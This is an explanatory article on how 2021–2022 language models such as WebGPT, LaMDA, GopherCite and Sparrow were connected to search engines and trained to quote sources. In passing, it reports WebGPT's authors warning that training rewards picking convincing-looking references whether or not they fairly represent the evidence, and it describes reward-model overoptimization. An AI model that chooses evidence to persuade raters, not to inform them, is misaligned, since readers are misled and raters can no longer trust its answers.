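# Browser-assisted and search-augmented question answering in language models, 2021–2022

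## Why language models were connected to search engines

A search-augmented language model receives text from a search engine before or while it answers. In 2021 and 2022, OpenAI, Google, its sister company DeepMind, and Meta (Facebook until October 2021) built such models and trained them to answer from the search results. Some of the models also displayed their sources. Earlier language models usually answered only from what they had learned in training, so they made false statements confidently and had no information more recent than their training text.

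### Answering from memory

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To generate an answer, a program adds a likely token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. A typical model in 2021 answered questions using only this process, without looking anything up.

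The probabilities come from pretraining. Engineers run the network over an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions an optimisation procedure adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, also called parameters) to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes pretraining Google's conversational model in this way on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. The largest version has 137 billion parameters, and its pretraining took about 58 days on 1,024 of Google's specialised chips. The procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. A fact gets into the weights only to the extent that it helps to predict text, and *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021) compares the result to lossy compression.

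When a language model lacks a detail, it still produces fluent text, because training rewards fluency most reliably. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, about Kyunghyun Cho, a machine-learning professor at New York University. GPT-3 described him as a Korean former Go champion working at Google/DeepMind and listed conference posts and prizes. Cho told the researchers which statements were false. The answer reads like an academic biography, and a reader who had never heard of Cho could not tell the invented parts from the rest.

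A separate problem is that some answers change after a model's training ends. Thoppilan and colleagues give the examples "How old is Rafael Nadal?" and "What time is it in California?" They found that larger models, which may memorise more of their training text, made more claims that a known source could back, but memorising does not help with questions like these. The researchers also considered updating the model continually, but doubted that anyone could gather enough data or build enough capacity to keep up with everything a user might ask about.

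### Two kinds of false answer

More training corrects some false answers and makes others worse. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of questions that some people answer falsely, gives an example of each. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, but the product is 152,643. The model failed to generalise from the arithmetic in its training text, and a better-trained model should do better. GPT-3 also answers that smashing a mirror will bring you seven years of bad luck. The training text contains that sentence, or something close to it, many times, so the model gives a false answer even though it has predicted the text well.

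Lin and colleagues call the mirror answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer with high likelihood under the training distribution. They asked four sizes of GPT-3 the same question. The smallest, with 350 million parameters, answered only "You smash a mirror", which the researchers count as true but uninformative. The largest repeated the superstition. This would be expected if larger models match their training text more closely. The researchers allow that odd wording in some of their questions may cause false answers instead, and they ran further experiments to separate the two explanations.

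*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) defines a hallucination as a false statement that looks plausible at a glance. It classes most hallucinations as failures to achieve the training objective, the same category as the multiplication error. GPT-3's biography of Cho is an example. No large body of text claims that he was a Go champion, so a perfect predictor of text would not have produced that claim.

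A search engine helps with the two kinds of error in different ways. A page about a person can supply the information a model lacks when it would otherwise invent a biography, but a model about to repeat a superstition needs to find an accurate page, since the superstition came from the web. When WebGPT, OpenAI's search-augmented version of GPT-3, was asked the mirror question, it answered that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues hand-picked the first answer as a success and the second as a failure, so the examples show that both outcomes are possible but not how often each occurs.

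### Retrieval before search engines

Researchers had been feeding documents to question-answering programs for years before 2021. In the systems that came just before WebGPT, the component that found the documents was itself a neural network. Dense passage retrieval (DPR), which Karpukhin and colleagues published in 2020, uses one network to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and another to turn the question into a vector of the same length. To compare the two, the system takes their inner product: it multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Nakano and colleagues write the rule that this family of systems shares as

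p(passage | query) ∝ exp(embed(passage) · embed(query))

where "embed" stands for the step from text to vector. The sign ∝ means that one divides each exponential by the sum over all passages, so that the probabilities add up to one. If one passage's inner product with the question is 2 higher than another's, the rule makes it e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

The rule makes search fast because the passage vectors do not depend on the question, so engineers can compute millions of them in advance and store them in an index. However, it compares a passage with a question only through that single number. A network that reads both together ranks passages better, as Shuster and colleagues note, but running one over millions of passages for every question would take far too much computation.

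DPR is trained on questions paired with relevant passages. Training raises the inner product of correct pairs relative to that of incorrect ones. REALM (Guu and colleagues) and RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation (Lewis and colleagues), both also from 2020, train the retriever together with the part that writes the answer. The probability RAG gives an answer depends on the probabilities of the retrieved passages, so training raises the scores of passages that make the correct answer more likely. RAG's retriever starts from DPR, and training updates its question encoder but not the stored passage vectors.

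These systems mostly answered short factual questions. Shuster and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, tested whether the same methods would stop a chatbot from making things up. Their baseline was BART-Large, a 400-million-parameter network that they trained on conversations about Wikipedia topics. They compared it with eight variants that retrieved passages from Wikipedia, testing every system on topics absent from the training conversations. Researchers from the same laboratory judged 100 replies from each system. They saw the conversation, the human reply, the knowledge behind the human reply, and the retrieved document that shared the most words with the model's reply. They marked whether any of the model's reply was factually wrong (the hallucination column below), whether it contained some correct knowledge, and whether it made them want to continue the conversation.

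| System | Passages retrieved | Hallucination | Knowledgeable | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-Large | none | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

RAG-Token can draw on a different passage for every token. FiD-RAG encodes each passage separately and combines them only when it writes the reply. The four variants left out of the table had hallucination rates between 9.6% and 21.0%.

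With about 100 replies per system, the standard error is between three and five percentage points. The drop from 68% is far too large to be chance, but the ranking of the retrieval variants is mostly uncertain. The rise from 7.9% to 19.8% when FiD-RAG received 25 passages instead of 5 looks real, and it suggests that a model given more text has more facts to mix up. The test also favored retrieval, since the people in the training conversations had themselves worked from Wikipedia.

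Komeili and colleagues later compared BART-Large with and without a search engine on another set of conversations. Crowdworkers marked 7.1% of the unaided model's replies as factually incorrect, against 5.3% with search. The two studies are not exactly comparable because their topics and training data differed, but much of the gap between 68% and 7% for the same base network probably comes from how the replies were checked. The crowdworkers ticked boxes while they chatted, whereas the laboratory's researchers in the earlier study had the reference text to check against. Nakano and colleagues likewise found that their raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations, and gave up on measuring them directly.

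### From a trained retriever to a search engine

In one reply in the Facebook experiment, the model called the footballer Thierry Henry the current manager of Monaco. That was true when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made but not when they published. A stored index becomes outdated just as a model's weights do, although replacing it takes less computation than training a new model.

This is one of three drawbacks that Komeili and colleagues list for stored indexes. Another is size. Their index held about 109 million English web pages, cut into 250 million passages, which is still a small part of the web. The third is that a home-made retriever doesn't benefit from the ranking that search companies have tuned over decades. They instead trained a network to write a search query from the conversation, sent the query to Microsoft's Bing, and gave the resulting pages to a second network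 that wrote the reply. Nakano and colleagues chose Bing for similar reasons. They add that people use search engines well, so a model can learn to use one by copying them.

The change made training harder. Inner-product retrieval is differentiable, so one can calculate how a small change in each of the retriever's weights would alter the error in the final answer, and adjust all the weights at once. Nobody outside Microsoft can do this with Bing, because it takes a string of words and returns a list of pages, and a training signal cannot pass back through it. The laboratories instead had to teach the model to write good queries by showing it examples or rewarding good results. But the resulting system is easier to inspect, because anyone can read a query and see which pages it returned, whereas people cannot interpret a vector by reading it.

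Connecting a model to a search engine also exposed it to the errors and abuse on the open web. Komeili and colleagues expected search engines' own safety filtering to help with the abuse, and regarded fact-checking as a separate research problem.

### Teaching a model to use what it finds

A model that has only been pretrained cannot operate a search tool, because it has never seen the format of the commands. The usual remedy is supervised fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on examples of the desired output. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but the examples now come from people doing the task or from model outputs that people have approved. OpenAI calls fine-tuning on records of people doing the task "behaviour cloning". The model copies whatever those people did, so it is unlikely to get much better than they are.

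A reward model avoids this problem by learning from judgements instead of examples. Paid raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Engineers then train the reward model, a separate network, to give a higher score to the answer a rater would probably choose. Judging an answer is often easier than writing one, and the trained network can score any number of new answers. The simplest way to use it is best-of-n sampling, which draws several answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score.

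Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to write answers that raters prefer. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes the choices that led to a high score more probable. Because the reward model only approximates the raters' preferences, too much training against it produces answers that score well but that people do not like, a failure called overoptimization. WebGPT's developers therefore reduced the score by a penalty that grew as the trained model diverged from the original model.

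### The systems of 2021 and 2022

Facebook released BlenderBot 2 in July 2021, with a search component from Komeili and colleagues. The same group then built two successors, SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3. *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge* (Shuster, Komeili and colleagues, 2022) describes SeeKeR as a single network that writes a query, picks out the relevant text and then composes a reply. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a chatbot that was opened to the American public. DeepMind's first system was GopherCite, described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) applied GopherCite's methods to a conversational model, Sparrow.

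| System | Date and developer | Parameters | Search method | Evidence the user sees | Training after pretraining | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2 | July 2021, Facebook | 2.7 billion, plus 400 million for the query writer | Model writes a query for a search engine (Bing in the experiments) | None in the reply itself | Supervised fine-tuning | Komeili and colleagues |
| WebGPT | December 2021, OpenAI | 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion | Model searches Bing and browses pages as text | Numbered references with extracts from the pages | Behaviour cloning, then best-of-n sampling with a reward model; reinforcement learning tried as well | Nakano and colleagues |
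| LaMDA | January 2022, Google | 2 billion to 137 billion | Model queries a toolset: retrieval system, calculator, translator | Web addresses of sources | Supervised fine-tuning, including training to rate its own candidate replies | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| GopherCite | March 2022, DeepMind | 280 billion | The user's question goes unchanged to Google Search | A verbatim quotation and the document's title | Supervised fine-tuning, reward model, reinforcement learning | Menick and colleagues |
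| SeeKeR | March 2022, Meta | 2.7 billion (dialogue version) | Model writes a query for Bing; only pages also in a stored web crawl count | None in the reply itself | Supervised fine-tuning | Shuster and colleagues |
| BlenderBot 3 | August 2022, Meta | 3 billion, 30 billion and 175 billion | Model writes a query for the search engine Mojeek | On a click: the query, the chosen document and the text taken from it | Supervised fine-tuning | Shuster and colleagues |
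| Sparrow | September 2022, DeepMind | 70 billion | Model writes a query for Google Search | A fragment of a page, up to 500 characters | Supervised fine-tuning, reward models, reinforcement learning | Glaese and colleagues |

OpenAI and DeepMind trained their three systems on raters' choices between answers, and these are also the systems that put quoted text directly beside the answer. A rater choosing between two paragraphs on an unfamiliar subject needs something to check them against, and both laboratories give this as a reason for showing quotations. Google and Meta trained mainly by imitation, which doesn't require raters to choose between answers.

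### Preferred, supported and true

An answer is preferred if a rater chooses it over another, and supported if the evidence shown with it is enough to verify it. Neither determines whether the answer is true. Lin and colleagues use a strict standard of literal truth about the real world, so they count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false no matter how many astrology pages say so.

An answer can be true, supported by its source, or preferred by raters without being the other two. When asked what kind of dog Scooby-Doo is, GopherCite answers that he is a Great Dane and quotes a sentence about the cartoon that mentions a talking Great Dane. If it had quoted a sentence that named only the human characters, the answer would still have been true but unsupported. WebGPT's reply about wishes had the opposite problem. A page that preaches the power of thought does support the claim, but WebGPT's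 developers present the reply as a case of quoting an unreliable source. "No comment" asserts nothing false, so it counts as truthful on TruthfulQA, but few people would prefer it to an answer. A rater may also prefer an answer because its references look convincing. Nakano and colleagues warn that their own training gives the model an incentive to pick convincing references, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly.

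Menick and colleagues tried to keep false answers from counting as supported. They told raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false, regardless of what the quotation said. This catches an error only when the rater recognizes it, and raters may miss imitative falsehoods, which are by definition claims that many people have written down as fact.

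## Letting a model search and read the web

WebGPT's model searched the web as a person would, writing queries, choosing results, skimming pages, going back from unhelpful ones, and copying out what mattered. LaMDA and Sparrow also wrote their own queries, as Meta's chatbots did, but received only short excerpts of the pages returned. GopherCite's model took no part in the search.

### WebGPT's text browser

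Nakano and colleagues built a text-only browser. At each step, a program writes a summary of the browser's current state, including the question, the text of the page at the cursor and a record of past actions. The model responds with one command from a fixed list. The program then carries out the command and writes a new summary.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Bing and opens a page of results |
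| Clicked on link, with the link's number | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page, with some text | Moves to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the text as a reference if it occurs on the current page |
| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with 1, 2 or 3 | Moves that many steps through the page |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
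| End: Answer | Stops browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Stops browsing and skips the answer |

If the model writes anything other than a valid command, the program ignores it but still counts it toward the action limit. The limit was 100 actions in the evaluations. Browsing also stops when the saved quotations reach a maximum total length. No command fills in a form, so the model can follow links but cannot edit the pages it visits.

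The model begins every step with a fresh context, and the summary is its only record of earlier steps. This keeps the prompt from growing with every page, but once the model moves on, it no longer has access to any fact it read and didn't quote. People who demonstrated the task could remember what they had done, so the researchers didn't show them the record of past actions.

Quoting matters even more in the answering phase, because the model can no longer see the pages. When browsing ends with at least one reference saved, the program gives the model the question followed by the numbered extracts, each with its page title and domain name. Everything in the answer therefore has to come from the extracts or from GPT-3's own weights. The extracts are genuine, because the program saves a quotation only if it finds the words on the page, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. To save tokens,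 the model can give just the beginning and end of a long passage.

### Turning pages into text, and hiding some of them

A web page is mostly layout code, menus and scripts, which would waste a language model's limited context. When the model clicks a link, a script fetches the page and simplifies it with Mozilla's Readability tool. The script then numbers the links, notes where links to other sites lead, and replaces each image with its written description. An image without a description, such as an unlabeled chart, becomes a marker showing only that an image was there. The script converts the rest of the page to plain text. It also extracts text from PDFs, but the model gets an error message for other file types and for pages that fail to load.

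The researchers also had the program remove every search result and link that led to Reddit or to Quora, a question-and-answer site. Most of their questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum, and one of their tests compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit. Without this filter, the model could have found the original thread and copied an answer from it.

Copies of a thread can appear elsewhere, so the program also blocked any page that shared ten consecutive words with the question, or with the reference answer if there was one. This rule could also block a good article that repeated the question in full. Neither filter measured a page's reliability, so Nakano and colleagues relied on Bing's own filtering and on their instructions to the people who wrote and judged answers.

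### One episode, step by step

The following invented episode illustrates the commands. The question is "Why do some trees turn red in autumn while others turn yellow?"

| Step | Command | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search: red and yellow autumn leaves cause | A list of results appears, with numbered links |
| 2 | Clicked on link 3 | A forestry college's page on autumn colour opens |
| 3 | Find in page: red | The cursor moves to a paragraph on anthocyanins, the red pigments |
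| 4 | Quote: two sentences from that paragraph | The program saves them with the page's title and domain |
| 5 | Back | The results appear again |
| 6 | Clicked on link 1 | An error message appears, because the page repeats the question word for word |
| 7 | Back | The results appear again |
| 8 | Clicked on link 5 | A botanical garden's page opens |
| 9 | Scrolled down 2 | A paragraph on yellow pigments comes into view |
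| 10 | Quote: one sentence from that paragraph | The program saves a second reference |
| 11 | End: Answer | Browsing stops |

The model now receives the question and the two extracts. It cites the first extract for its claim that some trees produce a red pigment in autumn, and the second for its claim that yellow pigment was in the leaves all summer but hidden by the green. If it had skipped step 10, it could still have explained the yellow leaves from memory, but a reader would have had no reference to check.

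The episode used 11 of the 100 actions, two of them on a page that the filter blocked. A model that keeps clicking on blocked pages or mistyping commands can reach the limit with few references saved. If it has saved none, it cannot write an answer.

### LaMDA's draft and revision

LaMDA drafts a reply from memory, then looks up the claims in the draft and rewrites it. Thoppilan and colleagues contrast this with the method of Komeili and colleagues, who gave the model search results before it wrote anything. Revising a finished draft let Google's researchers train for factual accuracy without losing the gains from separate training for safety and conversational quality.

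The model sends its toolset a single string of text without specifying which tool to use. The toolset runs the string through the calculator, the translator and the retrieval system, then joins the results into one list. The calculator turns "135+7721" into 7856 but returns nothing for a question about a tennis player's age. The translator turns "hello in French" into "Bonjour". The retrieval system returns either a short database entry, such as "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35", or a snippet from a web page with the page's address.

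The same network drafts replies and researches them, and it is trained on each as a separate task. In the research task, it receives the conversation and the draft, and begins its output with a marker showing whether the text that follows is for the toolset or the user. If the text is a query, the program runs it and adds a result to the model's input. The model can then write another query or a final reply. For example, if the draft gives Nadal's age as 31 and the toolset returns 35, the model rewrites the sentence with the correct age. No hand-written rule sets the number of queries, but the program caps it to prevent an endless loop.

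In a longer example, with the maximum set at four, a user asks what LaMDA thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. The draft praises them and adds that she was one of the artists who inspired Joan Miró. This is very unlikely, because Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. The model sends the query "Miró and Gascoigne" and gets back a snippet from an Australian gallery's catalogue about how she came to art late in life. It then sends the same query again, which makes the toolset return the second-ranked snippet, about her practising Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. The final reply leaves out Miró and includes the flower arrangement and the gallery's address.

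Neither snippet contained anything about Miró's influences, so the search did not refute the false claim. LaMDA had learned to replace claims that the results did not support. This is more useful than replacing only claims that the results contradict, since few web pages state that Gascoigne did not inspire Miró. This approach would presumably also remove some true claims that a short snippet left out.

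### Sparrow's search turns

Sparrow treats a search as part of the conversation. Its underlying model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, continues a transcript in which each line begins with a participant's name. Glaese and colleagues added two participants, Search Query and Search Result, to the usual User and Agent. When the program writes Search Query at the end of the transcript, the model continues with a query. The program sends the query to Google, takes a fragment of up to 500 characters from a returned page, and adds it as the Search Result. The program then writes Agent, and the model continues with a reply that can draw on the fragment.

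Writing a new search query is particularly useful in conversation. In one exchange with Sparrow from September 2022, a user asks about the astronauts on the International Space Station and then asks, "What do they do up there?" Google would return few useful results for that question alone, but Sparrow uses the earlier turns in its transcript to identify who "they" are before it searches.

The researchers used people's choices between replies to train the model to write search queries. Raters picked the best of four possible replies, two of which used search results. A good query tends to bring back a useful fragment and so lead to a better reply, so the rater's choice is also evidence of how good the query was. Raters saw the fragment the model had used, which was the only text from the web that could have shaped the reply. WebGPT's raters also saw the extracts from which the model wrote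 its answer, but not the pages it had read and didn't quote.

In its strongest configuration, Sparrow writes two queries and takes two results for each. It writes one reply from each of the four results and four more without any search, and reward models pick one of the eight. The program did not block forums. Glaese and colleagues suspect that this is one reason people could still provoke Sparrow into giving medical advice or repeating stereotypes, because it often found web text that convincingly supported such replies.

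### GopherCite's retrieval step

GopherCite passes the user's question to Google unchanged, but in their experiments Menick and colleagues added instructions about which sites to search. For many questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of mostly short factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, they restricted the results to Wikipedia. For ELI5 questions they excluded Reddit, for the same reason WebGPT's developers did.

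The program downloads up to ten of the top results and extracts their text. Many pages are too long for the model's context, so the program finds the snippet that Google displayed and keeps the text around it, starting at most 500 characters before the snippet. It discards a page if it can't find a close match for the snippet, which happens when the page has changed or the text extractor dropped that part. The model then writes answers, each based on a single document and supported by a verbatim quotation. The program cycles through the documents until it has enough answers, and a reward model chooses the best.

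GopherCite chooses its source later than WebGPT does. WebGPT's model has to pick a link from its title and a few lines of text, before reading the page. GopherCite writes an answer from each retrieved document and then selects the best answer.

Menick and colleagues also compared searching only Wikipedia with searching the web through Google. Raters judged whether answers to 115 questions from Natural Questions were both plausible and supported. When a supervised version of the model gave one answer per question, 58.3% passed using Wikipedia and 50.4% using Google. When the reward model selected from 64 answers, 74.8% passed using Wikipedia and 80.0% using Google. The margins of error are six to eight percentage points, so neither difference is conclusive. But this reversal would be expected if the wider web has both worse and better pages than Wikipedia and the reward model favors answers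 based on the better ones.

### Search without any training

The simplest design leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Internet-augmented language models through few-shot prompting for open-domain question answering*, Lazaridou, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2022) put search results into a few-shot prompt, which contains worked examples for the model to imitate. Their team at DeepMind used Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model on which GopherCite is based. GopherCite and Sparrow both started from prompted models of this kind, before any training on human judgements.

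The method sends the question unchanged to Google and downloads the top 20 results, which average about 2,000 words each. It cuts them into paragraphs of six sentences and ranks the paragraphs by how many distinctive words they share with the question. The top 50 go to the model one at a time. Each prompt has 15 examples, each with a piece of evidence, a question and an answer, followed by the new paragraph and the new question. Results were consistently worse when the question came before the evidence.

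For questions with free-text answers, the model wrote four answers from each paragraph, giving 200 candidates. The researchers tried several ways to score them. The simplest was p(answer | question, paragraph), the probability the model assigns to the answer given the question and the paragraph. But a model may assign a high probability to a name copied from a paragraph about something else. Their best method combined this score with other probabilities, above all p(question | paragraph, answer). If a paragraph is about the wrong television series, the original question is improbable given that paragraph, so its candidates rank lower even when the model gives the answer a high probability.

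They tested the method on four datasets. Questions in Natural Questions usually require one fact, while those in HotpotQA require at least two. The task in FEVER is to judge whether a claim is true. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no questions that link unrelated facts, such as "Could a sloth hypothetically watch an entire episode of Scrubs underwater?" The first two rows below give the percentage of answers that matched the reference answer exactly, and the last two give the percentage of correct labels.

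| Dataset | Gopher from memory | With Google, simple score | With Google, combined score | With the correct passage supplied | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 25.8 | 32.7 | 38.4 | 61.7 | 51.4 |
| HotpotQA | 21.2 | 26.3 | 30.3 | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| FEVER | 44.5 | 52.0 | 57.2 | 66.6 | 73.2 |
| StrategyQA | 61.0 | 64.6 | 66.2 | 80.4 | 63.6 |

Search helped on every dataset, but much of the gain came from trying many paragraphs. When the model wrote a single answer from a single paragraph, it scored 23.1% on Natural Questions, compared with 21.7% from memory. The comparison in the table is fair in this respect, because the model answering from memory also had 200 attempts.

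On Natural Questions, the system was better at finding information than at using it. The correct answer appeared somewhere in the 50 paragraphs for 85% of the questions, slightly more than the 84% for dense passage retrieval with Wikipedia, yet the system answered only 38.4% correctly. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since a correct answer in different words counts as wrong and the right string can appear in an irrelevant paragraph. But Gopher reached only 61.7% even when the researchers gave it the correct passage, so it often failed to use good evidence.

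HotpotQA was harder for the search engine. One question asks how Yeshahework Yilma's mother was related to the emperor who ruled Ethiopia from 1930 to 1974. A person would probably look up the mother and the emperor separately. With the whole question as a single query, the answer appeared in the 50 paragraphs for only 55.5% of questions.

With search, a 7-billion-parameter model also beat the 280-billion-parameter model without search on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and it needed only five paragraphs on Natural Questions. Search does little for a model that cannot combine the facts it retrieves. The smaller models gained little on FEVER and StrategyQA, where those below 7 billion parameters did about as well as random guessing when answering from memory.

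Lazaridou and colleagues also checked whether search helped with recent events. Gopher's training text ended in November 2020, so they selected 80 questions about facts from 2021 onwards. The model answered 15.8% correctly without search and 22.4% with it, a difference of about five questions. They suggest that Gopher's outdated knowledge may have conflicted with the retrieved evidence. With so few questions, the result only weakly supports the idea that search keeps a model up to date, which was one of the main reasons for adding it.

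### What each design gives up

| Design | What the model controls | Web text available when it writes the answer | Model outputs per answer | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Queries, links, scrolling, quotations, when to stop | The extracts it chose to quote | Up to 100 commands and one answer, for each of up to 64 attempts | Quotes an unreliable page, or garbles what it quoted |
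| LaMDA | Queries, when to stop | Snippets of a sentence or two, or database entries | A draft, up to four queries in the published example, and a reply | Gets snippets that don't address the claim |
| Sparrow | Queries | One fragment of up to 500 characters | Two queries and eight replies | Finds persuasive text for a bad reply |
| GopherCite | Nothing in the search | A long stretch of one document | Up to 64 answers | Finds evidence for only part of the answer |
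| Lazaridou and colleagues | Nothing in the search | One paragraph of six sentences | 200 answers | Misses facts that need a second search |

The simpler designs do not always take less computation. Lazaridou and colleagues generate and score 200 answers for one question. WebGPT could still take the most computation, because each of its 64 attempts can involve a separate browsing session. That allows up to 6,400 commands for one answer, although the example above needed only 11 in its single session. WebGPT's commands also have to run in sequence, since each depends on the page the last one opened, whereas GopherCite can generate all its answers in parallel.

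GopherCite was trained on contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, far more than Sparrow's 500 characters, so it can find a detail well away from the snippet that Google picked out. But it takes each answer from one document, while WebGPT can quote more than one page. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire that lies on the River Aire and has a rugby league team, GopherCite answered Castleford and quoted a sentence about the team that did not mention the river. Raters marked the answer as unsupported.

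It is hard to tell how much the extra control helped. The five designs used different base models, training data and test questions, so they can't be ranked by their published scores. Nakano and colleagues report that the answering phase accounted for slightly more of the variation in reward-model scores than browsing did, even though browsing took many more steps. For ELI5 questions, then, writing a good answer from the references mattered at least as much as finding good references.

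Control should matter most when the right second query depends on what the first one found. WebGPT and LaMDA can search for the name of someone's mother and then search for the mother. Sparrow cannot do this within a single reply, because it writes both queries before seeing any results, and GopherCite searches only once. Lazaridou and colleagues reached the same conclusion from HotpotQA, and proposed that a model learn to break a complex question into simpler queries.

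## Making a model quote its evidence

After finding web text, a model still has to show the reader which part supports its answer. WebGPT, LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow each displayed evidence in a different form, and the form determines how much work it takes to check a claim.

### What the reader sees

WebGPT puts bracketed numbers after its sentences, each pointing to an extract it saved. For example, when someone asked why we treat certain words as "bad", the model saved five extracts from three pages and cited two of them, both from a Vermont Public Radio page. The answer's opening sentence has no number, so the reader has to decide whether it is common knowledge. A reader can quickly compare a numbered sentence with its extract, but has to open the source page to find out whether the extract represents it fairly. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT's invented statements are typically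 mistakes in paraphrasing or combining information, which a reader can catch by comparing the answer with the extracts.

LaMDA gives a web address, either at the end of the reply or as a link on particular words. In the Gascoigne example, the model's input included the sentence about Japanese flower arrangement, but the user got only the address of the gallery's page and had to find the sentence there. Some replies have no address. Thoppilan and colleagues explain that the toolset attaches addresses to snippets from the open web, but not to the calculator's results or to direct answers such as the current time.

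GopherCite shows one quotation and the title of the document it came from. Sparrow shows the page fragment it received before replying. It doesn't pick out a supporting sentence, so the reader has to find the relevant part of the fragment, if there is one.

| System | Evidence shown | When the evidence is fixed | Left for the reader to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Numbered extracts, with page titles and domains | Before the answer | Whether each extract supports its sentence and represents its page; any sentence without a number |
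| LaMDA | A web address | After a draft, before the final reply | Where the page makes the claim, and whether the reply repeats it correctly |
| GopherCite | One verbatim quotation, with the document's title | After the answer | Whether the quotation covers the whole answer, and what the surrounding text adds |
| Sparrow | One fragment of a page | Before the reply | Which part of the fragment bears on the reply, if any |

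In all four cases the reader also has to judge whether the source is reliable. A domain name or web address helps with this more than a title does.

### Writing the answer and the quotation as one string

GopherCite's model writes its answer and its evidence as a single piece of text, with punctuation marks that separate the parts:

```
%<Claim>%(Document title)%[Quote from document]%
```

The answer to the question about Scooby-Doo's breed looks like this, with the names of the four teenagers cut from the quotation to save space:

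```
%<A Great Dane dog.>%(Scooby-Doo)%[This Saturday-morning cartoon series featured ... and their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo.]%
```

A program splits the string at the marks and displays the claim and the quotation in separate boxes. This format let Menick and colleagues use a large language model as it was, rather than a specialised network that selects a span of the document, because the model could produce quotations as it produces any other text, by predicting the next token.

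A language model writes from left to right, so the format fixes the order in which it computes probabilities:

P(answer, evidence | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) · P(evidence | answer, question, documents)

The equation is a general rule of probability and holds for any model. The format makes the model compute the two factors on the right separately, in the order written.

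One benefit is that engineers can score an answer without its quotation. Suppose the model gives "A Great Dane dog" a probability of 0.8 and is then equally likely to quote any of four sentences that mention the breed. Each complete string has a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.2 and only one possible quotation would produce an equally probable string, even though the right answer is four times as probable. Stopping the calculation at the end of the answer removes this distortion. Engineers can also write an answer themselves and have the model continue with a quotation for it.

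Writing the answer before the quotation also has a drawback. The model can see the documents when it writes the answer, so the answer can depend on them, but it can't depend on a quotation that doesn't exist yet. The model can then fit the quotation to whatever answer it gave. WebGPT's model, by contrast, saves its extracts before it writes the answer.

### Holding the model to the document's words

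A model that writes a quotation token by token can change a word or invent a sentence. GopherCite's developers prevented this with constrained sampling. At every step, the model produces a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Before the program draws the next token, it rules out those that would break the format or depart from the source. The rules depend on which part of the string the model is writing:

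1. Inside the claim, the program allows any token.
2. Once the model closes the claim, it must open a document title, and the program allows only tokens that spell out the title of a document in its context.
3. Once the title ends, the model must open a quotation. The first token can be any token that occurs in the documents.
4. After that, the program allows only tokens that continue a passage matching everything quoted so far, or the mark that ends the quotation.
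5. Once the quotation ends, the program allows any token again, including the marks that open another claim.

Suppose the model has quoted as far as "and their talking", which occurs only once in the document. The model might give "dog" a probability of 0.7, "Great" 0.2 and the closing mark 0.1. The document continues with "Great", so the program rules out "dog", and the probabilities become two-thirds for "Great" and one-third for the closing mark. The model still determines where a quotation begins and ends, but the words in between must match the document. A quotation that starts with a common word such as "the" can continue in many ways at first, but usually in only one after a few more words.

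Supervised fine-tuning lasted only 60 steps of 128 examples each, because the researchers wanted to keep the model close to the original Gopher. Even so, about 75% of the fine-tuned model's quotations on held-out data were verbatim without any constraint. The other quarter were altered in some way, and a reader who trusted the quotation marks would not notice.

The GopherCite researchers describe their constraint as a prototype that lacked some features, so during reinforcement learning they also subtracted a penalty from the reward for a malformed quotation, a title that matched no document, altered wording, an empty claim or a very short quotation. GopherCite's method prevents inaccurate quotations, whereas WebGPT's browser checks a quotation only after the model has written it, so an inaccurate one wastes an action.

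A quotation can be accurate and still be irrelevant. Menick and colleagues prompted Gopher, before any fine-tuning, to answer ELI5 questions with constrained quotations, and raters found 20.7% of the results both plausible and supported. This rose to 42.1% when Gopher wrote only the answer and a program then found the passage that best matched the answer's wording. The second method also chose among eight attempts, so the quotations don't explain the whole difference. Still, the simple word-matching program evidently chose evidence at least reasonably well compared with Gopher without fine-tuning.

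### Whether the model used what it cites

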